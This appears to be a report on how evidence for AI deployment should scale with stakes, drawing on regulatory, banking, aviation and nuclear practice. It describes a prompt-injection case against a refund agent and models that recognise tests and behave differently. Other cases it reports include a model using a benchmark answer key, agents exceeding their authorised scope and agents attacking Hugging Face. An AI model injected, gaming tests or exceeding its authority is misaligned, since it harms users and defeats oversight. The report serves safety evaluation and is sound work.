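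According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, OMB exempted national security information and routine statistics, and kept significant authority to decide what counts as highly influential. OMB also exempted urgent health and safety decisions so that review would not delay a warning. This fits the threshold rule that a precaution needs less evidence than an assurance of safety.

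OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the bulletin, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Office of Management and Budget's Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* still describes the discretion the bulletin gives agencies. The threshold has stayed at $500 million while prices have risen, so it now covers somewhat smaller effects in real terms than it did in 2004. People can also disagree about which class a document belongs in, as the EPA later found.

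### The Aqua Book and the rail franchise

The UK wrote its guidance in response to an expensive mistake. In August 2012, the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over from Virgin on the West Coast main line, one of the country's busiest railways. Virgin challenged the decision in court, and in October the department cancelled the competition because it had found serious errors in its own work.

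One of the errors made the loans required from bidders' owners too small. Each bidder's owners had to promise a loan in case revenue fell short, and officials used a model to work out how much. The model's results were in constant prices, with inflation removed, but officials treated them as cash amounts. The contract was to last at least 13 years, and at 2.5% inflation, a payment 13 years away is 38% larger in cash than in constant prices. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost of the cancelled competition to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

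An uncertainty interval wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because an estimate can be precise and still be in the wrong units. Someone outside the team might have found the mistake in an afternoon by comparing the model's documentation with its use.

After the cancellation, Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how departments checked their models. He recommended that every business-critical model have a named senior owner. The Treasury followed his review with *The Aqua Book* in 2015, which distinguishes the roles of the commissioner, who needs the analysis, the analyst, who does it, and the analytical assurer, who checks it. The analyst and the assurer must be different people.

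Checking should be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the analysis. For a simple, low-risk spreadsheet, the analyst's own tests and a colleague's check may be enough. For a complex model behind a major decision, departments can add external peer review or an audit. The Aqua Book also says analysts should explain the remaining uncertainty to the commissioner, who otherwise can't judge how far to rely on the answer. The book is guidance and is not legally binding.

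### Bank model-risk rules

Banks use models to set prices, approve loans and estimate how much capital they need. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It defines model risk as the harm that can come from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Even a correct model can create this risk if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. An AI time horizon can be misused in the same way if someone reads it as a staffing forecast.

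The central idea is "effective challenge", in which people who did not build the model examine its assumptions and limits. They need the skill to find problems, incentives that don't reward approval, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validators check whether the model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The more a bank depends on a model, and the more it could lose, the more thorough this work should be.

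Srivastava notes that US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance in April 2026, and that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance. The guidance therefore covers a conventional statistical model that a bank uses to predict loan losses, but not a language model used for the same forecast, although the bank's possible losses are just as large.

Regulators may have good reasons for the exclusion. Validators can examine the equations of a conventional loan model, while a language model may give different answers to the same question and change when its supplier updates it. But a bank should not read the exclusion as a finding that these models are low-risk. It can still compare their forecasts with later losses and give the comparison to someone with the power to stop their use.

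### What rises with the stakes

| System | What makes the demands stricter | Lighter demands | Stricter demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB bulletin | Impact above $500 million in any year, or novelty, controversy, precedent or wide interest among agencies | A form of peer review that the agency chooses | A broad panel from outside the agency, a written reply, and public comment where feasible |
| Aqua Book | Risk and complexity of the analysis | The analyst's own tests and a check by a colleague | External review or audit; a senior owner for a business-critical model |
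| SR 11-7, until April 2026 | Reliance on the model, its complexity and the possible loss | Simpler validation | More thorough validation by independent staff who can get the model changed |

In all three systems, higher stakes bring more checking, often by people further from the original work. None sets a maximum error rate that falls as the sums grow. This makes sense for analyses that nobody can repeat 300 times. An agency can't rerun the economy to see how often its forecast fails, so it has to rely more on people who can criticise the reasoning.

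The systems give critics different powers. Under OMB's stricter class, an agency must answer its reviewers in public but may disagree with them. Under SR 11-7, a challenge counts as effective only if it can lead to changes. Public answers work well when outsiders know enough to object, as with a published forecast. For an internal budget that no outsider will see, a reviewer who can send the analysis back is more useful.

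OMB, the Aqua Book and SR 11-7 also differ in how their requirements become stricter. OMB uses a fixed threshold, which is easy to apply but gives an agency a reason to estimate an impact just below it, such as $490 million. The Aqua Book and SR 11-7 use a sliding scale, which avoids a sudden jump in requirements, but two reasonable managers may choose very different amounts of checking for the same model.

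Level 2 covers spending decisions that range from a few weeks of computing time to a programme that employs hundreds of people. An organisation can apply the six requirements to all of them and vary who does the review. It might accept a colleague from another department for decisions up to $1 million and use an outside reviewer above that. Novel or controversial claims should go to the outside reviewer regardless of the sum involved, since a colleague may share the team's assumptions.

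## Evidence for deployment and certification

People who depend on a released AI system rely on a model together with its instructions, tools, data, permissions and safeguards. Changing any of these can change the effects of an error. Srivastava calls this combination a configured system and argues that every deployment decision is about that system, while most test scores describe only the model.

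Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. Someone hides an instruction in a note that the agent reads. The agent tries to pay a refund above its limit while sending the customer a sensible reply. An evaluator who scores only the replies would count this as a success. A check on the payment server, outside the model, determines whether any money leaves the company.

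Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is a weakness of the model, but the release decision also depends on how well the safeguards work.

A Level 3 decision must meet the Level 2 requirements and six more. They combine R-BED, safety-case practice and recent work on test recognition, and nobody has tested the combination.

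| Level 3 requirement | For the control room adviser |
|---|---|
| An exact description of the configured system | Model version, instructions, data feeds, permissions and staffing |
| Claims with limits that the decision maker sets before testing | Unsafe advice in fewer than 1 in 100 incidents |
| Measurements of each safeguard that the decision relies on | The share of planted errors that staff refuse |
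| A comparison of behaviour in tests and in realistic use | The same incidents, shown as test items and as live data |
| A safety case that includes the doubts | A page that links each claim to its evidence and weaknesses |
| A named approver who neither built nor evaluated the system | The head of network operations, for one winter |

### From a test result to a decision

R-BED keeps three separate records. The test result contains the counts and intervals. The evidence assessment gives each claim a status and explains why it has that status. The deployment decision records who authorised what, and on which conditions. Because these records are separate, someone has to defend each step from "no failures in 25 attempts" to "approved".

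Each claim has one of four statuses:

- Supported: adequate evidence backs the claim, but only for the versions, conditions and period that the test covered.
- Refuted: the evidence shows a violation.
- Unresolved: crucial evidence is missing or too weak.
- Not applicable: someone has written down why the claim doesn't matter here.

In the refund example, the company allows at most 10% of attempts to force an over-limit refund to succeed during a small pilot. None of 25 attempts succeeds, but the 95% interval reaches 13.7%, so the claim is Unresolved. The company then adds an independent authorisation check on the server, and a reviewer from outside the building team makes 60 attempts. None succeeds, and the interval now reaches only 6%, so the claim is Supported for the pilot. The check makes the system safer but doesn't improve the model, which still requests the refund when attacked.

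The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval can determine whether a claim is Supported or Unresolved. Srivastava uses a two-sided interval for the refund agent, although the method's general formula for clean tests is one-sided. With 30 clean attempts, the upper bound would be 9.5% by the one-sided formula and 11.6% by the two-sided one, so the status would depend on the formula if the limit set for the claim fell between them. An organisation should therefore choose the type of interval when it sets the limit.

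### Why unresolved does not mean safe

The most important of R-BED's eight authorisation rules is that an unresolved claim does not count as safe. If the claim concerns a high-consequence harm, the organisation may not fully deploy the system until it resolves the claim. Without this rule, the organisation could release a system because nobody had found a problem, even if it had never checked for one.

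Several other rules prevent organisations from getting around this requirement. An organisation can't deploy a system while evidence refutes an important claim. Where the consequences are high, the team that built the system can't be the only source of evidence, and the approver can't also be the evaluator or the business owner. The organisation must record the remaining risk as an upper bound or state that it has no estimate, so that nobody mistakes a missing estimate for zero risk.

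When evidence is missing, the organisation can restrict the system, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix the problem and retest, or stop. A restriction has to block the route to harm, not just expose fewer people to it. Srivastava permits the refund agent a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests only because the server checks block the harmful actions. If a grid operator tries its adviser in one control room out of twenty, an error would affect a smaller area, but the line crews in that region would still be unprotected. An interlock that prevents any line with a registered crew from being energised would protect them.

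Absolute prohibitions are harder to satisfy. The refund agent still can't be fully deployed because the claim that it never completes an unauthorised refund is unresolved. No finite number of clean trials can prove "never", so a strict reader might block the system permanently, but Srivastava accepts formal proof as evidence that a control works. Engineers can realistically prove that a short piece of ordinary server code rejects every refund above a limit. They can't yet prove this for a large language model, so absolute limits belong outside the model.

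The benefit of a safeguard also needs a cautious estimate. In a hypothetical test, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 cases without a control and in 1 of 80 with it, so the control seems to remove 96% of the harm. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound without it. This gives 0.41, so the evidence supports a reduction of only 59%. Estimates for combined controls depend on whether their errors are independent. If one control misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, together they miss 2% when their errors are independent, but 10% if every failure that gets past the better control also gets past the other.

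A system can also cause harm without failing. An adviser might meet every technical claim and still recommend cutting off the same poor district in each shortage because it has the fewest priority customers. R-BED therefore calls for evidence about the consequences of correct behaviour and of misuse, which tests for failures don't provide.

R-BED remains one author's untested proposal. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. One open question is whether the rules would stop releases that experts consider unsupported without also stopping many good ones.

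### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A release usually depends on several claims, and a safety case connects them. The writer starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the smaller claims together are enough to support the main one.

Suppose the main claim is that version 4 of the grid assistant is safe enough to advise staff in the northern control room this winter.

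| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice is rare | None in 300 simulated incidents | The incidents come from only 30 basic scenarios |
| Staff refuse most unsafe advice | They refused 46 of 50 planted errors | Real errors may look more convincing |
| The assistant can't operate breakers | Engineers inspected the network and found no connection | A planned upgrade would add one |

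The argument is that the assistant can cause harm only if it gives unsafe advice and staff follow it. Taking the 300 simulations at face value, the upper bound on unsafe advice is about 1%. Staff missed 4 of the 50 planted errors, which gives an upper bound of about 17%. Multiplying the two gives at most about 1.7 harmful incidents in a thousand. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the joint confidence is at least 90%. In a control room with 200 incidents a year, that is at most about one harmful incident every three years.

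If only the 30 scenarios count as independent trials, the bound on unsafe advice rises to 9.5%, and the combined figure rises to more than three harmful incidents a year. The answer changes almost tenfold depending on how many trials are independent, so the operator's next step is to write more scenarios.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers of general-purpose models typically argue that a model can't do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Arguments from inability are the simplest to test, but they no longer hold once models become capable enough. OpenAI, for instance, could no longer make this argument about Astra's cyber skills once it determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level.

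Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, question whether safety cases suit frontier AI models. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and the method works less well when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a hazard that nobody thought of, so a well-organised one may create false confidence.

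The objection is much stronger for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything than for an adviser with one job in one control room. Even for the chatbot, a written case has some value because critics can see which hazards it leaves out, but it shouldn't count as proof that its list of hazards is complete.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety case that relies on tests assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this assumption can fail. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key.

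Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined a model's internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. Opus 4.7 voiced a suspicion in about 9% of transcripts from an alignment evaluation. A developer that only searches transcripts for such remarks may therefore miss many cases.

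Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it can. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the internal signs of recognition that Anthropic found, because Anthropic did not also measure how behaviour changed with those signs.

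Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where *P_T* is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like settings and *P_D* is how often it occurs in realistic ones. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer wants to claim that it schemes in at most 10% of real uses. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25%. The claim fails even though the test score looked comfortable. It could have survived a gap of up to five points.

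Running more of the same tests doesn't reveal a gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in real use, and neither does averaging over a mixture of settings. If half the runs look like tests and half look like real use, a model that misbehaves in every realistic run and no others has a misbehavior rate of 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both settings.

Vishwarupe and colleagues restrict what a developer may claim according to the kind of claim and what is known about the gap.

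| Type | Example | What the developer may still say |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can write a working exploit" | The model did this under the test conditions |
| ED-degraded | "The model deceives users in 5% of conversations" | A rough range, or a limit in one direction |
| ED-inverted | "It deceives users in under 10% of conversations", when tests suppress deception enough to break the limit | Only the rate in tests; nothing about deployment |
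| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | A weaker claim, with a note on what evidence is missing |

Tests give stronger evidence of danger than of safety when a model may recognize that it is being tested. If the model builds an exploit during a test, it can build one, whether or not it recognized the test. Failure to build one is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have held back.

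The paper proposes an audit called TRACE to measure the gap. The auditor states the claim in measurable form and prepares test-like and realistic versions of the same tasks. Independent raters try to tell the versions apart. The auditor then runs the same model on both and removes possible clues one at a time to see which change its behaviour. Finally, the auditor limits the claim to what the results support.

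A grid operator could show its assistant the 300 incidents first as numbered test items and then in the format of its live data feed. If the assistant gave unsafe advice nine times in the live format and never in the test format, the operator would have to withdraw its 1% claim.

TRACE can fail if a capable model recognises the realistic version as a test too. Developers could also train a model to ignore the known clues without making its behaviour consistent elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the audit only to published reports and not measured the differential for any model. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment shows why the restriction is reasonable, but not how large the gap is in ordinary use.

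### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

Anthropic judges its models against capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on periodic risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. R-BED has no such exception, because a competitor's progress has no bearing on whether an organisation's own system is safe.

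Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected. Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with experience from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, a review of the models' training and a direct alignment assessment. These lines of support may share a weakness, because a model that hides its aims well could pass the assessment, and earlier models might have done the same.

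Anthropic also explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so critics can challenge that assumption directly. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may find mistakes, but it can't count as independent because the assessment is about Claude models.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached these judgements in September:

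| Question | Judgement | Main reason or response |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1)? | Treated as yes | Anthropic added the expanded biological safeguards it uses on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Can it help make novel ones (CB-2)? | No | It differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that had ruled that model out |
| Has it reached the threshold for automating AI research? | No | It is far from replacing researchers, and AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development |
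| Could misalignment cause a catastrophe? | The risk is low | The August risk report |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the company had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cyber evaluations.

Anthropic states that external testing agreed with its judgement on AI research. METR (2026) did that testing under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. It studied whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, but did not check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Their matching conclusions count as evidence, but only for one row of the table.

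The CB-2 judgement for Opus 5.5 depends partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. This saves work and is sensible when two models are very similar. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, the error carries over to Opus 5.5. Small improvements from one model to the next can also add up over several releases. Comparison becomes more tempting when tests stop distinguishing between models. The commentator thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests for that earlier model were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on impressions.

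Opus 5.5 also got the best scores so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, which has thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this testing still has limits, although it now includes longer tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Under the rules of the Evaluation Differential, the scores support a claim about behaviour in simulated scenarios, and extending that claim to behaviour in use would need a comparison with realistic conditions.

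### OpenAI's decisions to hold back

Pre-release tests can miss failures in a configured system. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on one task for a long time, then paused access when the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not caught. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model further, gave users more control, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In R-BED's terms, OpenAI moved from a restricted release to repair and retesting.

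OpenAI applied a similar standard to training in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until smaller runs could "establish more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This requires evidence before any customer depends on the model, which makes sense because a model can do damage during training. However, an outsider can't check whether a requirement for "more evidence" has been met. A safety case for training would need to state how much evidence was enough, and for which claims.

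In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI's claim was that the model always stays within that scope, the tests refuted it. If the claim allowed a small rate of violations, the decision depended on what rate OpenAI would tolerate. In either case, the violations count as evidence even if the model knew it was being tested.

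A developer's release decisions also reflect its own definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A blackout that killed 50 people would be far below that threshold. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, but a grid operator can't use this definition for its own decisions.

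The published frameworks also leave developers a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 risk management criteria, with totals ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores predate the 2026 revisions, measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and use criteria from a framework that some of the same researchers had helped to write. Even so, outsiders can't check a judgement that risk is "low" if the company has never said how much risk would be too much.

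### What the EU Code requires of evaluations

Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices fit the Code and a California law.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code's safety chapter into a template. Under the template, a developer always assesses four risks: cyber attacks, mass-casualty weapons, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Its evaluations should meet these standards:

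- Testers try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, so that a weak prompt doesn't make it look harmless.
- The results are valid inside and outside the test, and others can reproduce them.
- Open-ended testing looks for behaviour that nobody predicted.
- Independent outside evaluators get the most capable versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.
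- The developer completes a full assessment before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to cover later gains in capability, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. They add that developers often leave it out. In the scheming example, the measured rate was 5% and the limit was 10%, so the margin was five points. The gap between tests and use was 20 points, far more than the margin. A developer can't tell whether its margin is large enough without some estimate of that gap.

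The developer must also explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead. That report would be useful to a grid operator, but it couldn't replace the operator's own assessment, because the developer doesn't know which data feeds, permissions and staff the operator will combine with the model.

### What aviation software can teach

In aviation, the amount of evidence required has long depended on how severe a failure could be. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards organisation RTCA, is accepted by aviation authorities as a way to show that an aircraft's onboard software meets their safety rules. Engineers first assess what a software failure could do to the aircraft. This assessment determines the software's level and how many objectives the developer must meet.

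| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The standard's level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires twelve more independent checks. One of the added objectives concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the program's logic. For the instruction "if the crew is clear and the line is isolated, close the breaker", testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

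Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. The DO-178C standard, which sets no failure rate for software, therefore relies on evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked the software.

Three principles of aviation certification transfer well to AI. The severity of a possible failure determines what evidence is required before anyone sees a result, independent checking increases with severity, and developers record exactly which version they tested. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, while AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds. None of this helps if engineers misjudge the severity of a failure,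 as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Much of the technical evidence used to certify aviation software doesn't transfer to language models. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to written requirements, but nobody can point to the weights in a language model that implement "never energise a line with a crew on it". Code coverage also becomes uninformative, because almost any prompt runs nearly the same code. A test can therefore exercise most of the program and reveal little about how the model will answer the next prompt. Finally, unlike aviation software, a general-purpose model has no defined function until someone configures it for a use.

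Engineers can use both traditions by dividing the system. They can build the interlock that protects line crews as conventional software, with written requirements and full logic tests, and let the AI model work only within the limits the interlock enforces. Aviation guidance similarly allows a lower assurance level for one component if an independent component would catch its failures. The severity of the aircraft-level failure stays the same, which is consistent with grading inherent consequence.

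An interlock can enforce only rules that engineers can write down, such as blocking current from a line where a crew has registered. Choosing between cutting off a hospital and risking an overloaded transformer takes judgment, so the operator still needs evidence about how good the model's advice is and whether staff can recognise bad advice in time.

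## Evidence for national security, critical infrastructure and irreversible actions

If an AI system opens breakers on its own, its first serious mistake may kill someone. The operator can't learn by trial and error, so it needs evidence before the first use. If the system only advises control room staff, they can refuse a bad recommendation and the operator can withdraw the system.

Level 4 decisions also tend to involve opponents who adapt. Suppose the assistant has a flaw that appears for only one in a million patterns of sensor readings. A test of 300 random incidents has a 0.03% chance of finding it, but an attacker who discovers the pattern can send it every time. Srivastava therefore gives deliberate misuse its own formula:

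$$E[L_M \mid A] = P(\text{attempt})\; P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt, controls})\; E[S \mid \text{success}]$$

The expected loss is the chance of an attempted attack, times the chance that it gets past the controls, times the average severity of a successful attack. The chance of an attempt changes as attackers learn what the system can do. A red team's result applies only to the version of the system it attacked and the amount of effort it put in.

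Past cases are also scarce. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and often give a very broad range. They recommend setting limits with a margin of safety. If experts put the yearly chance of a city-wide blackout from automatic switching anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, an operator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 can't claim to meet it, even if a middle estimate falls below the limit.

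### Why testing runs out

Suppose a system that runs continuously fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, testers need a failure-free run of

$$T \geq \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Testing alone cannot certify that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, because the test would take three billion hours. Even with ten thousand copies running in parallel, it would take 34 years, and it would have to start over with each new software version.

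The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). That estimate covers only one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this method to data from six experimental programs. The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. By their estimates, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it.

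The method is slow because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put an upper bound on how bad it might be.

They also work out what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After a failure-free run of length *t₀*, the chance of a further failure-free run of length *t* is

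$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

An assistant that has run for a year without a failure has a 50% chance of running another year without one and a 9% chance of running ten more. Greater confidence has to come from what people knew before the test. A good record with earlier products adds only a little. If a company's method has produced ten highly reliable systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a 92% chance that the eleventh will be highly reliable too.

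Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Grid incidents are also rare, and a computer that simulates one a second would take about five weeks to run the three million needed for a limit of one in a million.

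However, a person has to decide whether each answer was right, which would take 50,000 hours at one minute per incident. The simulator can detect an overloaded line by itself, but it can't determine whether the assistant should have cut off a hospital or a waterworks. Even if every answer were checked, the bound would apply only to simulated incidents, and a rare failure may well come from something the simulator leaves out.

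### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers face the same problem with emergency shutdown systems and machine controls. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. Each level limits the probability of failure per use for functions needed no more than once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously.

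| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test for the weakest claim in the band, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 demands, or 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 demands, or 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 demands, or 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 demands, or 34,000 years |

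The last column is a calculation and not part of the standard. It shows that testing can support a claim about a function that rarely has to act, but soon becomes impractical for one that acts continuously.

Engineers choose a safety function's SIL based on how much risk the function has to remove. Suppose pressure in a vessel gets dangerously high once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, so it needs SIL 3. If a separate relief valve already prevents nine out of ten explosions, the function may fail once in 200 demands and needs only SIL 2. A decision at consequence Level 4 therefore doesn't automatically require a SIL 4 function.

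For software, IEC 61508 mostly prescribes development and checking methods that are stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. A SIL 4 label on software is therefore mainly evidence of how people built it, and nobody has measured whether the software meets the failure rate in the table.

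### The UK nuclear regulator's commissioned report

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to study how far such methods work for AI. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, except in the simplest applications.

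Nuclear engineers normally justify software by showing that its developers followed excellent practice and by commissioning independent checks of the finished product. AI weakens both kinds of evidence. Developers can't trace requirements to a model's weights, because the training data in effect serve as the specification. If they retrain the model to correct one error, its behaviour may change on any other input. Independent testers can't assume that a model that is correct on two nearby inputs will also be correct on the inputs between them.

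Adelard therefore recommends justifying the whole system around the AI, including its operators, sensors and limits. How hard that is depends on how much the AI is allowed to do.

| Autonomy | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Finds plant documents | It may leave out something important |
| Advice | Points out an unusual reading | Staff may trust it too much or ignore it |
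| Limited control | Adjusts one valve within a fixed range | Nobody can predict which inputs will make it fail |
| Full autonomy | Plans actions across several systems | Nobody can list all the sequences it might choose |

Adelard expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It suggests starting with uses that do not affect safety.

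An organisation can defend using an AI component by showing that the rest of the system tolerates its failures, that other components stop those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. The first defence is the easiest to check. If ordinary hardware stops a valve from opening beyond a safe flow rate, no output from the AI can push the flow above that rate. But Adelard notes that a random number generator would be equally safe behind the same limit. The organisation still needs evidence that the AI does the job better than a simpler device.

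The third defence appeals to a grid operator. If staff give an unsafe command in one incident in 2,000 and the assistant does so in one in 5,000, switching to the assistant should prevent accidents on average. But twenty copies of one assistant can all fail in the same storm, which staff in twenty control rooms seldom do, so Srivastava asks for a stress scenario as well as an expected loss. The operator assumes a severe but plausible event, such as that storm, and works out whether the grid could survive it, without having to estimate how likely the event is. A low expected loss does not make up for a failed stress test.

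The report is an analysis, not an experiment, and it doesn't bind the regulator. Adelard lists many questions for further research, including what counts as a failure of an AI component. Like R-BED, the report advises placing limits outside the model.

### Limits and proofs outside the model

The interlock that protects registered line crews is small enough that engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its code never lets a dangerous command through. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input.

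Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons for caution. People and proof software make mistakes, and a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. If a crew forgets to register, the interlock will do what the engineers proved it would, and the crew may still die. The operator would need other protection for that case, such as earthing the line before work starts.

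In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no practical software problem was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance. Engineers have made progress since then. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. But such proofs are still demanding, and Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that they become manageable only if engineers design the system for them. An operator that wants a proof should keep the interlock simple from the start and avoid adding features that depend on the AI.

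### Safeguards that fail together

Operators rarely rely on one safeguard. Suppose an interlock misses 10% of unsafe commands and a human checker misses 20%. How many get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones. Out of 100 unsafe commands:

| Which commands the checker misses | Commands that get past both |
|---|---|
| 20 that the interlock blocks | 0 |
| The same share of those the interlock blocks and those it misses | 2 |
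| All 10 that the interlock misses, and 10 others | 10 |

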